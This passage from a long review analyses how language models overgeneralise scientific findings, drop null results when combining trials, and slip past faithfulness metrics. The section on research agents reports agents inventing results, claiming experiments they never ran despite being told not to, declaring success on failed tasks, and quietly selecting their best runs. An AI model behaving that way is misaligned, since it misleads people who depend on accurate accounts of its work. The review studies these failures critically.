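| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |
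| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the Claude models for summarising science because, as a group, they had the lowest scores. Peters and Chin-Yee also write that they did not observe the tendency to overgeneralise in Claude models, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised summaries, although only 20 of the abstracts it summarised were generalised. The estimated odds ratio was 2.28 (p = 0.064), with a 95% interval of about 0.95 to 5.45 calculated from the published coefficient and standard error. This result is inconclusive, and Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's likelihood ratios help readers avoid the error of treating it as the absence of a tendency.

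ChatGPT-4.5 scored 21%, with a p-value of 0.047. Peters and Chin-Yee count it among the six models that broadened findings by a statistically significant amount, although their correction for multiple tests set the threshold at 0.025. Its score is too close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's for the difference to mean anything.

Newer models did worse on average. With the simple request, the mean score on the medical abstracts was 18.5% for the four older models and 32% for the six newer ones. Scores rose from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 and from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3, though ChatGPT-4.5 scored lower than ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest preference training as one explanation, because raters may favour confident and broadly applicable answers.

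### Comparison with expert summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of the 100 full-length articles with expert summaries of the same articles published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

An odds ratio is easy to misread. The odds are the share of texts with a feature divided by the share without it. If 40% of expert summaries were generalised, the odds would be 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives 3.23, which corresponds to a share of about 76%. The phrase "nearly five times more likely" in the paper's abstract could therefore describe a little less than a doubling of the share. The paper also describes LLaMA 3.3 70B as 39 times more likely than the original abstracts to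 contain generalised conclusions. This can't be a ratio of shares for the medical abstracts, because 20% of them were already generalised and a model's share could be at most five times that.

The 4.85 also combines models with very different odds ratios. Four of the six batches of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo or the ChatGPT version based on it, and their ratios ranged from 2.1 to 6.5. The ratio was about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models.

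The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, but this result is inconclusive. The odds ratio was 1.35, with an interval of about 0.76 to 2.38, so the experts may also have broadened some findings.

### Temperature and the accuracy prompt

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0, the model almost always picks the most probable next word. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, with an interval of roughly 50% to 88%. Only 400 of the summaries used this setting, and many chat websites don't let users change the temperature, so the finding is mainly useful to people who build summarising tools.

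Contrary to its purpose, the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with the simple request (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied greatly between models. Generalised summaries of the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 89 to 93 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall, although generalised summaries rose sharply for DeepSeek and fell for LLaMA 3.3 70B.

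Peters and Chin-Yee compare the accuracy prompt's effect to "ironic rebound" in psychology, where people told not to think of something think of it more often. They suggest, as an untested possibility, that mentioning inaccuracy makes inaccurate text more likely. Length may be a simpler explanation. A summary counts as generalised if it contains a single broad conclusion, so a prompt that produces longer summaries would raise the count even if each sentence were just as careful. Their regressions did not adjust for length. An experiment could separate the two explanations by fixing the number of sentences and replacing the warning with a positive instruction, such as "keep the tense and the population of the original".

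The result is a good reason not to rely on a general request for accuracy, but the evidence does not show that such requests always backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee tested one wording of the request and did not measure reliability as a whole. Peters therefore went too far in saying, in a statement published by Healthcare in Europe, that their findings "prove the opposite" of the assumption that asking ChatGPT to avoid inaccuracies gives a more reliable summary. Rollwage, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, thought a deeper analysis of prompts might have clarified the results.

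### A null result about coffee

One of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples comes from a trial with a null primary outcome. In *Acute Effects of Coffee Consumption on Health among Ambulatory Adults*, Marcus, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) texted 100 adults random instructions over two weeks to either drink caffeinated coffee or avoid caffeine the next day. The primary outcome was the daily number of premature atrial contractions, early heartbeats that start in the heart's upper chambers. People with more of them are more likely to develop atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

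Participants averaged 58 of these beats on coffee days and 53 on caffeine-free days. The rate ratio was 1.09 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.20, p = 0.10). The investigators had designed the trial to detect a 30% rise, which they considered clinically relevant. The interval excludes any rise above 20% and any fall of more than 2%, so by the investigators' threshold the result is evidence of no important effect. Someone who thought a 15% rise mattered would have to call it inconclusive.

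The interval describes the effect of being told to drink coffee. Participants did not always follow the instructions, so the effect of the coffee itself may be larger.

Marcus and colleagues concluded that coffee "did not result in significantly more daily premature atrial contractions" than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase the occurrence of premature atrial contractions". It kept the word "significantly" and did not claim that coffee has no effect, but it changed the past tense to the present. The original sentence describes one trial, whose participants were 39 years old on average and had no history of atrial fibrillation or heart failure. The present-tense version seems to also cover people with heart disease and the effects of drinking coffee for years.

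The present tense also makes "significantly" easier to misread. It is a statistical term in a trial report, but in a general statement about coffee many readers will take it to mean "by much". That reading is defensible for the coffee trial, because the interval excludes a 30% rise, but it would be wrong for the example trial. "The new drug does not significantly reduce relapses" would suggest that any benefit is small, although the data are compatible with 42% fewer relapses.

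People also broadened the coffee result. Marcus and colleagues begin their discussion by saying that coffee "did not result in more" premature atrial contractions, omitting "significantly" even though the average was higher on coffee days. In a later commentary, *Coffee's effects on cardiac arrhythmias, physical activity, sleep and serum glucose*, Marcus (2023) wrote that the team "found no relationship" between coffee and these beats. Both statements come closer than ChatGPT-3.5's to treating a null result as the absence of an effect. But Peters and Chin-Yee's rules would count both as restricted, because they are in the past tense and describe a particular study, so the score can miss the error that matters most in a summary of a null result.

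A faithful one-sentence summary of the primary outcome would be longer than any of these. It could read, "In 100 healthy adults, instructions to drink coffee led to about 9% more early atrial beats (confidence interval 2% fewer to 20% more), a difference that was not statistically significant and was smaller than the 30% rise the investigators considered important."

### From "safe" to "safe and effective"

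Another printed example concerns a catheter procedure for patients with chronic limb-threatening ischaemia, a severe lack of blood flow to the leg, who had no conventional surgical options. The researchers concluded that the procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek described it as "a safe and effective treatment option" with significant benefits for limb salvage and survival without amputation.

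DeepSeek changed a conclusion that doctors can carry out the procedure into one that patients do better because of it. The printed extract doesn't show whether the rest of the abstract reports outcomes that would justify this. Peters and Chin-Yee list the change as a shift from description to recommendation, but claiming benefit instead of feasibility seems more serious than any implied advice. The claim of safety was already in the original, and DeepSeek only put it into the present tense.

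In a similar case from their discussion, LLaMA 3.3 70B called dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, "effective and safe" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original abstract's conclusion was that, at two specified doses over 26 weeks, the drug controlled blood sugar better than placebo without affecting body mass index. The conclusion did not mention safety. The stock phrase "safe and effective" can easily add a claim about harms to a claim about benefit.

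Peters and Chin-Yee did not count how often models turn a null result into a claim of safety, such as calling the new drug in the example trial safe, and no other published study appears to have done so. Yun and colleagues came closest, using cancer trials with null results, but they did not count claims of safety or equivalence. In Live Science's article, Patricia Thaine, who runs Private AI, suggested testing which types of scientific claims models are most likely to overgeneralise. Null results would be an obvious type to include. A coder could classify each summary of a null safety result as "no difference", "safe" or "uncertain", and compare the label with the result's confidence interval.

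### Are broader summaries worse?

The coding records whether a summary is broader than its source, but not whether the evidence supports the broader claim. This is Grawitch's main objection in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*. If a model reads one trial and writes that statins reduce heart attacks, the statement raises its score even if many other trials have shown it to be true. Grawitch also argues that abstracts in elite medical journals are an unusually cautious standard. Readers expect a summary to explain what a result means, as a paper's discussion section does, and such explanations are normally in the present tense.

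Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this, writing that broad claims can be justified and that the public needs to know what results mean for people now. But they judge summaries by faithfulness to the text. Someone who asks only for a summary should get the claims that the text's authors made, and those authors may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it. The *Journal Watch* comparison gives this reply some support, because the experts were also writing summaries for readers and produced far fewer generalised conclusions than the models. But those experts wrote for clinicians, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers, for instance, might have broadened the findings more.

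Grawitch's comparison with discussion sections is less convincing, since Thelwall's ratings suggest that authors often state their main claim most cautiously in those sections. This is a reason not to use them to justify broader summaries, though it doesn't refute Grawitch's argument, because the ratings measured confidence, not scope.

The scores are therefore good evidence that many models from 2024 and early 2025 changed the scope of what they summarised, but they don't reliably show how many summaries were wrong. Some reports of the research have confused the two. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* says that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure is LLaMA 3.3 70B's score with the accuracy prompt, and the coders did not assess whether its conclusions were inaccurate.

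### How readers interpret generics

Whether the broader wording matters also depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each finding had a generic version ("statins reduce the risk"), a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how credible a finding was and how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

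Across all groups, participants rated past-tense versions 0.36 points less widely applicable than generics, and hedged versions 0.30 points less. They also rated past-tense versions slightly more credible than generics (by 0.05 points) and hedged versions less credible (by 0.14). There is little evidence here that the past tense makes a finding less persuasive.

Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points less widely applicable than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points less. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them more widely applicable than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points respectively, and also more credible, by 1.05 and 0.69 points. An expert may therefore write a generic with a narrow meaning in mind that a lay reader or a model will interpret more broadly.

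These results weaken the case for one remedy in the 2025 paper, Peters and Chin-Yee's suggestion that developers add a hidden instruction to summarise results in the past tense. When the wording changed from generic to past tense, psychologists' ratings of how widely a finding applied fell by 0.49 points more than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' ratings fell by 0.24 points more. Laypeople continued to treat past-tense findings as widely applicable. A past-tense rule would improve a model's overgeneralisation score, but it might do little for laypeople, who most need protection. Peters and colleagues did not test other remedies, such as describing the patients or giving the interval.

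In the survey, the researchers asked how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who answered, 64% preferred "this study suggests that" and 6% preferred a plain generic (a general claim with no hedging). ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, and one of its explanations was that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek-V3.1 usually agreed with the human participants.

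This preference would help explain why models write so many generics, but the experiment can't establish a cause, and rating a sentence is a different task from summarising a paper. High ratings may sometimes be right, since a model can draw on other research about the same finding. The laypeople were fairly well educated (179 of 192 had bachelor's degrees). None of the 18 findings was a null result, though three were claims that a treatment or vaccine was safe.

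### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test, with the same coding, on models released since March 2025. Grawitch tried their three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using their article as the text to summarise, and the shifts did not reliably appear. He presents this as an anecdote, and a test on one article can't show that the problem is gone in newer models.

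There is better evidence that current systems still overstate their sources, but it comes from other tasks. *Faithful by Design* reports that unsupported claims were the main failure of all three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models summarised 200 trials from the ClinicalTrials.gov registry. Registry entries leave less room for persuasive prose than journal abstracts do, so these claims are less likely to be spin copied from the source.

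The most recent test, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), covers systems that search for documents and write a report with citations. The researchers extracted each report's main conclusions and used models to gather evidence for and against each one from the cited documents. A model then scored each conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that it was materially stronger or broader than the evidence. On the largest of four question sets, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5, 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

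These percentages can't be compared with the 2025 scores, because here the systems combined many documents and were judged against the strength of the evidence rather than the wording of an abstract. Still, the advice to choose Claude for summaries now looks dated. The Claude models stayed closest to their sources in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, but in this one they overstated the evidence about twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

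## How null results are lost when models combine studies or report their own experiments

A system that combines several studies can describe each one correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. It has to preserve the direction, size and certainty of every result, and any disagreement between the studies. The phrase "no significant difference" contains none of this information, so null results are especially easy to lose.

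### Why counting verdicts fails

Suppose three trials of the same size compare a drug with placebo. In each, heart attacks are 50% more common on the drug, a risk ratio of 1.5 with a 95% interval of 0.83 to 2.70. The interval includes 1, so the difference in heart attacks is not statistically significant in any of the trials. A summariser that counts significant results would find that none of the three trials showed a significant harm, and might conclude that the drug is safe for the heart.

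Pooling the trials leads to the opposite conclusion. In the simplest method, the analyst averages the logarithms of the risk ratios and gives each trial a weight of one divided by its squared standard error, so that precise trials count for more. The standard error in each trial is

(ln 2.70 − ln 0.83) ÷ (2 × 1.96) = 0.301.

The three weights are equal, so the average stays at 1.5, while the standard error falls to 0.301 ÷ √3 = 0.174. The pooled interval is exp(ln 1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.174), or 1.07 to 2.11, with a p-value of about 0.02, so the three inconclusive results together are fairly good evidence of harm.

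More trials of this size would not correct the count. If the true ratio is 1.5, each trial has about a 27% chance of a significant result, so most will still be counted as showing no difference while the pooled evidence of harm grows stronger. The same could happen with the example trial, where patients had 6 serious adverse events on the new drug and 3 on the standard one. Four trials with those counts would give a pooled interval of 1.01 to 3.97, although none of them would show a significant difference on its own.

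Reducing each study to a verdict also hides disagreement between studies. Two trials with risk ratios of 0.67 and 1.5 can both be called null even though their estimates point in opposite directions, perhaps because the drug helps younger patients and harms older ones.

### How review authors grade certainty

A pooled interval can be narrow even if the trials behind it were badly run, so Cochrane reviewers use a framework called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for flawed methods, conflicting results, wide intervals, a poor match between the trials and the question, or signs that some studies went unpublished.

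Because the ratings apply to single outcomes, one review can contain strong evidence of benefit and weak evidence about harm. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reprints the results section from the abstract of a cholera vaccine review. Two doses of one vaccine cut cases by 76% (risk ratio 0.24, interval 0.08 to 0.65), with high certainty. On side effects, the section only reports, in one sentence, "no differences" between the vaccine and control groups, with no interval or rating. A summary that called the vaccine "safe and effective" would present both findings as equally well supported.

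In a review, "no evidence of an effect" can mean that no trial measured the outcome, or that trials measured it and the result was inconclusive. Neither is evidence that there is no important effect, and a faithful synthesis has to distinguish all three cases.

### Summaries of several trials before 2025

In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) used 3,619 Cochrane reviews to train BART, a language model from before ChatGPT, to write each review's conclusions from the titles and abstracts of its trials. A doctor rated 100 summaries from each of five versions of the system. For each version, at least 88 summaries read fluently, but only 34 to 54 agreed reasonably well with the Cochrane review's conclusions.

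In one example, the Cochrane review concluded that inhaled antibiotics "probably" improve lung function in cystic fibrosis, and that a pooled estimate of the benefit could not be calculated. BART replaced this with an unhedged statement that inhaled antibiotics "are effective" against the lung infection, followed by a call for more trials.

Part of the problem was that BART could take in only 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the reviews covered ten trials on average, with abstracts of about 245 words each. Marking the sentences that contained each trial's main finding raised the average rating for agreement from 2.92 to 3.46 out of 5.

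The raters also had trouble with weak evidence. On a check set of ten reviews, a second doctor gave scores 1.62 points higher on average. They disagreed most often when the Cochrane authors had found little reliable evidence but hinted at a possible benefit, and the summary mentioned only the lack of evidence. The instructions left open whether to mark such a summary as correct or as missing a finding, so a system's score depends on the rater's choice.

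Three years later, Ramprasad and Marshall (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials*. They built a working prototype that found relevant trials and summarised them, but judged its models unfit for medical use because the models tended to add unsupported statements.

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, asked whether such models weigh their sources at all. They tested systems up to GPT-4 on film reviews and Cochrane reviews. For the Cochrane reviews, they used the classifier RobotReviewer to label whether each summary reported a significant effect, then compared the label with the pooled result.

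They first shuffled the trials. The order should make no difference, but it often changed whether a summary reported a significant effect. This happened less often with GPT-4 than with most other models. They then took 139 reviews with conflicting evidence and removed trials so that the pooled result should switch between significant and null. GPT-4's summaries matched the pooled result 64% of the time on the original reviews and 53% of the time after the change.

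These percentages are rough. When RobotReviewer was applied to the summaries written by Cochrane authors, its output matched the pooled result only 68.6% of the time. About two thirds of the reviews had a null pooled result, so a system that always reported "no significant effect" would do about as well. The film reviews support the same conclusion more firmly because the researchers had a better measure for them. The tone of most models' summaries changed too little when the mix of good and bad reviews changed.

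As a remedy, DeYoung and colleagues had each model write five different summaries, chose one that agreed with the expected result, and gave no answer if none did. With one model, LED, this method gave no answer for 35.5% of the medical reviews. Abstaining is sensible when a wrong summary could harm patients, but the method can reject a correct summary because the researchers estimated the expected result by a majority vote of the individual trials' verdicts. For the three heart-attack trials above, the vote would be three to none for no significant effect, so the system would discard any summary that correctly reported the harm.

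Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, gave GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT the easier task of summarising the abstract of one Cochrane review at a time, where the reviewers had already pooled the results and graded the evidence. In the best setup, fewer than 10% of the summaries contained factual inconsistencies. One error was the claim that a group of antipsychotic drugs is effective for psychosis in dementia, when the review had found a negligible effect.

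Tang and colleagues use the term "certainty illusion" for a summary that is more or less confident than its source. In their example, a Cochrane review found moderate-certainty evidence that adding a procedure inside the brain's arteries to drug treatment raises the short-term risk of stroke and death, but the model's summary presented this evidence as low quality. Understating the evidence of harm makes the procedure look better, as spin does, even though the wording sounds cautious.

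### Tests against Cochrane conclusions in 2025

Polzak and colleagues built a larger test, MedEvidence, from 284 findings in 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave 24 models the studies behind each finding and asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment. The models could also answer "uncertain effect" if an analysis reached no definite conclusion, or "insufficient data" if the studies did not allow an analysis. DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Newer models have since replaced both.

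Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where they tended to give a plausible definite answer instead. They were also more accurate when the Cochrane authors had rated the evidence as more certain. Asking the models to describe each study's design and grade its evidence before answering did not remove the pattern, nor did extra training on medical text.

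The benchmark's annotators recorded "no difference" as the correct answer when Cochrane authors wrote "no significant difference". A model that answered "uncertain effect" because the confidence interval was wide would have been right about the evidence but marked wrong. This may explain some of the models' apparent errors, but it can't explain their poor results on questions where the Cochrane authors themselves expressed uncertainty.

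The comparison with experts is also uneven. The models had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and worked from abstracts for the rest, while Cochrane reviewers normally assess full reports. The models may have lacked scepticism partly because they had less information about how the trials were run.

Polzak and colleagues also measured how often the individual studies agreed with the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed and 41% when none did. The heart-attack example would fall into the second group, since no single trial supports the pooled finding. The gap partly reflects the method, because DeepSeek V3 also judged whether each study agreed, and questions it found easy from one study were likely to be easy from several.

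### Claim smoothing by research agents

Singha Roy and colleagues call the overstatement they measured in research agents' reports "smoothing". A smoothed claim meets three conditions:

- It is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence.
- Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
- As a whole, it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

A check that looks for one supporting citation per claim can catch fabrications, which have no support, but it will pass most smoothed claims because they have some.

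Singha Roy and colleagues used two separate agents, a support agent and a skeptic agent, to search for evidence on each conclusion. Another step grouped the passages they found by "aspect", the part of the claim they bear on. A judge model then scored the claim from 1 to 5, with 3 or more marking material overstatement.

One report, for example, concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than a design based on Stable Diffusion. In the paper on Emu3, a token-based model, Emu3 beat the Stable Diffusion model SDXL in human ratings but scored lower on an automatic benchmark. Grouping by aspect places these results next to each other. A tally of supporting and opposing documents would have had to count the whole paper as one or the other, which is the same mistake as counting verdicts from trials.

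The researchers tested seven systems on four sets of questions. Four of the systems were general models with web search, and the other three (Gemini Deep Research, DR Tulu and QUEST) were specialised research agents. The table shows each system's range, from its best question set to its worst.

| System | Claims scored 3 or more | Claims scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% to 27% | 1% to 3% |
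| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23% to 32% | 2% to 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45% to 54% | 3% to 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% to 60% | 5% to 9% |
| DR Tulu | 59% to 68% | 7% to 13% |
| QUEST | 55% to 73% | 12% to 23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85% to 93% | 23% to 35% |

Most overstatement was moderate, and few claims outside Gemini and QUEST scored above 3. Those that did often presented a problem as solved, for example by writing "fundamentally resolves" about a method that had only reduced it. Smoothing was more pronounced on questions about which of two approaches was better, because the agent tended to pick a winner and drop the qualifications.

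The exact rates are less reliable than the differences between the extremes. Two annotators scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. The judge's scores were within one point of the first annotator's for 93% of the claims, but that annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored 3 or more, so the judge may be too strict. The two annotators also often disagreed with each other by a point.

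One cause may be that agents don't read most of the pages they cite. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on short extracts in search results, which are unlikely to include a study's limitations. The researchers therefore had both models rewrite their reports with the full cited documents, with instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, or with the documents and instructions together.

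| Claims scored 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination removed more than half of the materially overstated claims without making the reports shorter. It is the best-tested remedy for overstatement in this kind of report, although the same model did all the scoring and the documents were still those the original search had selected. Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt, by contrast, made summaries broader. The difference may be due to the more specific instructions, the newer models or the different task.

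Singha Roy and colleagues did not count null results separately, and their method would only partly handle the three heart-attack trials. If a report concluded that the drug does not cause heart attacks, the support agent could cite the three null results and the skeptic agent could point to their wide intervals. The judge might mark the claim as too confident. But no step pools the trials, so the method might not reveal that the claim is probably false.

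### When agents invent results

Some agents now run experiments, mostly in machine learning, and write papers about them. Readers of these papers are in a weaker position than readers of a trial report, because the agent decides which runs to mention and few people will open its log files. A log can show that the agent reported a result no experiment produced, or that it reported real results selectively or too favourably.

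Early automated research systems sometimes reported false results. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, a 2025 assessment of Sakana AI's automated research system, found wrong or invented numbers in four of the seven manuscripts. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), by the developers of another system, describes papers in which the system reported additional experiments it had never run, even though they had told it not to. The invented experiments appeared in secondary analyses rather than in the main results, which a reviewer would be more likely to check.

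Newer agents still have this problem. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three frontier agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that they fabricated results and routinely failed to report experiments faithfully. An agent's claim of success is also poor evidence that it succeeded. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. Its claims matched the verified results only after the researchers made verification a required step.

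But a number that fails a check may still come from the agent's own files. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers with complete, public working files, written by nine agents including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Annotators checked 211 reported results from 18 submissions against those files. They found that 158 were properly supported, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 appeared nowhere. After adjustment for how the sample was chosen, misplaced numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

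Even the six missing numbers might have come from calculations that the agent did not save. The misplaced numbers included a baseline result reported as the new method's and a single run's result reported as an average over several runs. Such errors could turn a null result into a positive one or the reverse. The annotators did not label which method each error favoured, so we cannot tell from the data whether the errors amount to spin.

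### When agents report real results favourably

The wording of a real result can still mislead. One of the Sakana manuscripts described the algorithm it presented as energy-efficient. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) traces part of this claim to a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, less than 1%, while memory use rose. Jr. AI Scientist's papers also described patterns that were not evident in their figures. Checking the reported numbers against the logs would not catch either fault if the numbers were correct.

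Leaving out unsuccessful runs is closer to choosing a primary outcome after seeing the data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a 2026 case study by Owen, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the rules did not allow.

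Suppose a change to a model has no true effect, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will still score about 1.9 points above the average by chance. A paper that reports only this run presents a null result as a clear gain, even though every number in it is genuine.

Some automated research systems select results by design. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that the systems it tested used an internal reward to decide which experiments to report. They also sometimes used only part of a dataset, or generated their own data, without saying so in the papers they wrote. The researchers found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose favourable performance measures.

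It is hard to tell how common such selection is. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed, an AI judge recorded selective reporting in 5% of the relevant checks, compared with 52% for mismatches between the paper and the code. The 5% figure may be too low, because a judge can't count a failed run as an omission if the agent left no trace of it. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of the files or records that the task required, such as a plan written before the evaluation, a log for each run or a record of attempted work.

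Grades also depend on the judge's standards. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another model grade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12 on research integrity, while the original judge passed 6. No study appears to have directly counted how many of an agent's null results reach its final paper, and how many of those it describes as inconclusive.

Some evidence suggests that agents can report null results well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read the raw model outputs and all the code behind two agent-written papers. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them for negative results as the evidence came in. This surprised the researchers, and 7 of 11 people surveyed had expected the agents to cherry-pick. Subagents, which carried out parts of the work, invented or misrepresented results five times, but the agent in charge caught every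 case before the final draft. That agent had explicit instructions to double-check the subagents' work, and two papers are too few to show how often agents would behave this way without such instructions.

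## How faithfulness to a source is scored, and what the scores miss

Researchers who compare models have to check thousands of summaries, so they usually measure faithfulness with software. Most of the scores measure how much of a summary is supported by its source. A summary of a study with a null result can score well and still mislead by leaving that result out or slightly rewording it.

Three short summaries of the example trial show both problems. Suppose the source is the trial's results section, which gives the fatigue score and the relapse counts with their confidence interval, and states that the difference in relapses was not statistically significant.

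- **Faithful:** "In a trial of 400 patients, 20% relapsed within a year on the new drug and 24% on the standard drug. The difference was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to show which drug prevents relapses better."
- **"No difference":** "In a trial of 400 patients, there was no difference in relapses between the new drug and the standard drug. Patients on the new drug had less fatigue."
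- **Fatigue only:** "In a trial of 400 patients, those on the new drug had significantly less fatigue than those on the standard drug."

### Entailment scores

One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. An entailment model takes two texts and gives the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). To score a summary, researchers use the source as the first text and the summary as the second.

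Early attempts did little better than guessing. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributed this to length, because developers had trained the models on single sentences but applied them to whole documents. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence. Laban and colleagues instead compared every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary, then averaged the best match for each summary sentence. For the same summary, the best matches were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which gave a score of 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would have scored 0.985.

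A second version of SummaC has a small trained layer that uses all the sentence scores instead of only the best ones. It reached 74.4% balanced accuracy at telling consistent news summaries from inconsistent ones, where guessing would give 50%.

AlignScore, a later method, works similarly. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, finds the chunk that best supports each summary sentence, and averages the results. The larger chunks help when support for a sentence is spread across several sentences of the source.

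*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced small models that label a claim as supported or unsupported by a given document. Much of their training data came from GPT-4, which wrote documents that support a fact only if the reader combines two sentences. It then wrote copies without one of those sentences, so that they no longer supported the fact. The best of these models matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

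With several source documents, MiniCheck counts a claim as supported if at least one document supports it. This works poorly for claims that are supported only when the evidence is pooled. In the earlier example of three heart-attack trials, no single trial supports the claim that the drug causes harm, so MiniCheck would mark a correct synthesis as unsupported.

Entailment scores are still used. *Faithful by Design* scored each of its 1,800 trial summaries by the share of sentences that an entailment model gave a probability above 0.5 of being entailed by the trial record. The model compared each sentence with the whole record, although Laban and colleagues had found that such models fail on long documents.

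### Why "no difference" is a hard case

"No difference in relapses" can be read in at least three ways. If it describes the patients in the trial, it is false, because 48 relapsed on one drug and 40 on the other, so the right label is contradiction. If it means that the drugs prevent relapses equally well, the right label is neutral, because the trial neither shows this nor rules it out. But many doctors use the phrase as shorthand for "no statistically significant difference", and in that sense the right label is entailment.

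Negation adds to the difficulty. A positive sentence stays true when it loses an adjective, so "there was a significant difference" entails "there was a difference". After "no", the inference only runs the other way, so "no significant difference" does not entail "no difference", just as "no red cars" does not entail "no cars". The two phrases also share almost all their words, and a model that has learned to accept shortened versions of a sentence may accept "no difference" too.

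Human labels can reinforce the mistake. The labels in Polzak and colleagues' benchmark equate the two phrases, and a checker trained on labels like these would learn to do the same. MiniCheck avoids part of the problem because it counts both contradiction and neutral as unsupported. But it still has to accept or reject the shorthand, and the label "unsupported" doesn't show whether the source contradicts the claim or only fails to establish it.

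Even if the entailment model interprets the phrase correctly, the wrong correction can raise the score. Suppose the model gives the "no difference" sentence about relapses 0.30 and the fatigue sentence 0.98. The summary scores 0.64. Deleting the relapse sentence raises the score to 0.98 and leaves only the fatigue result.

### Question answering scores

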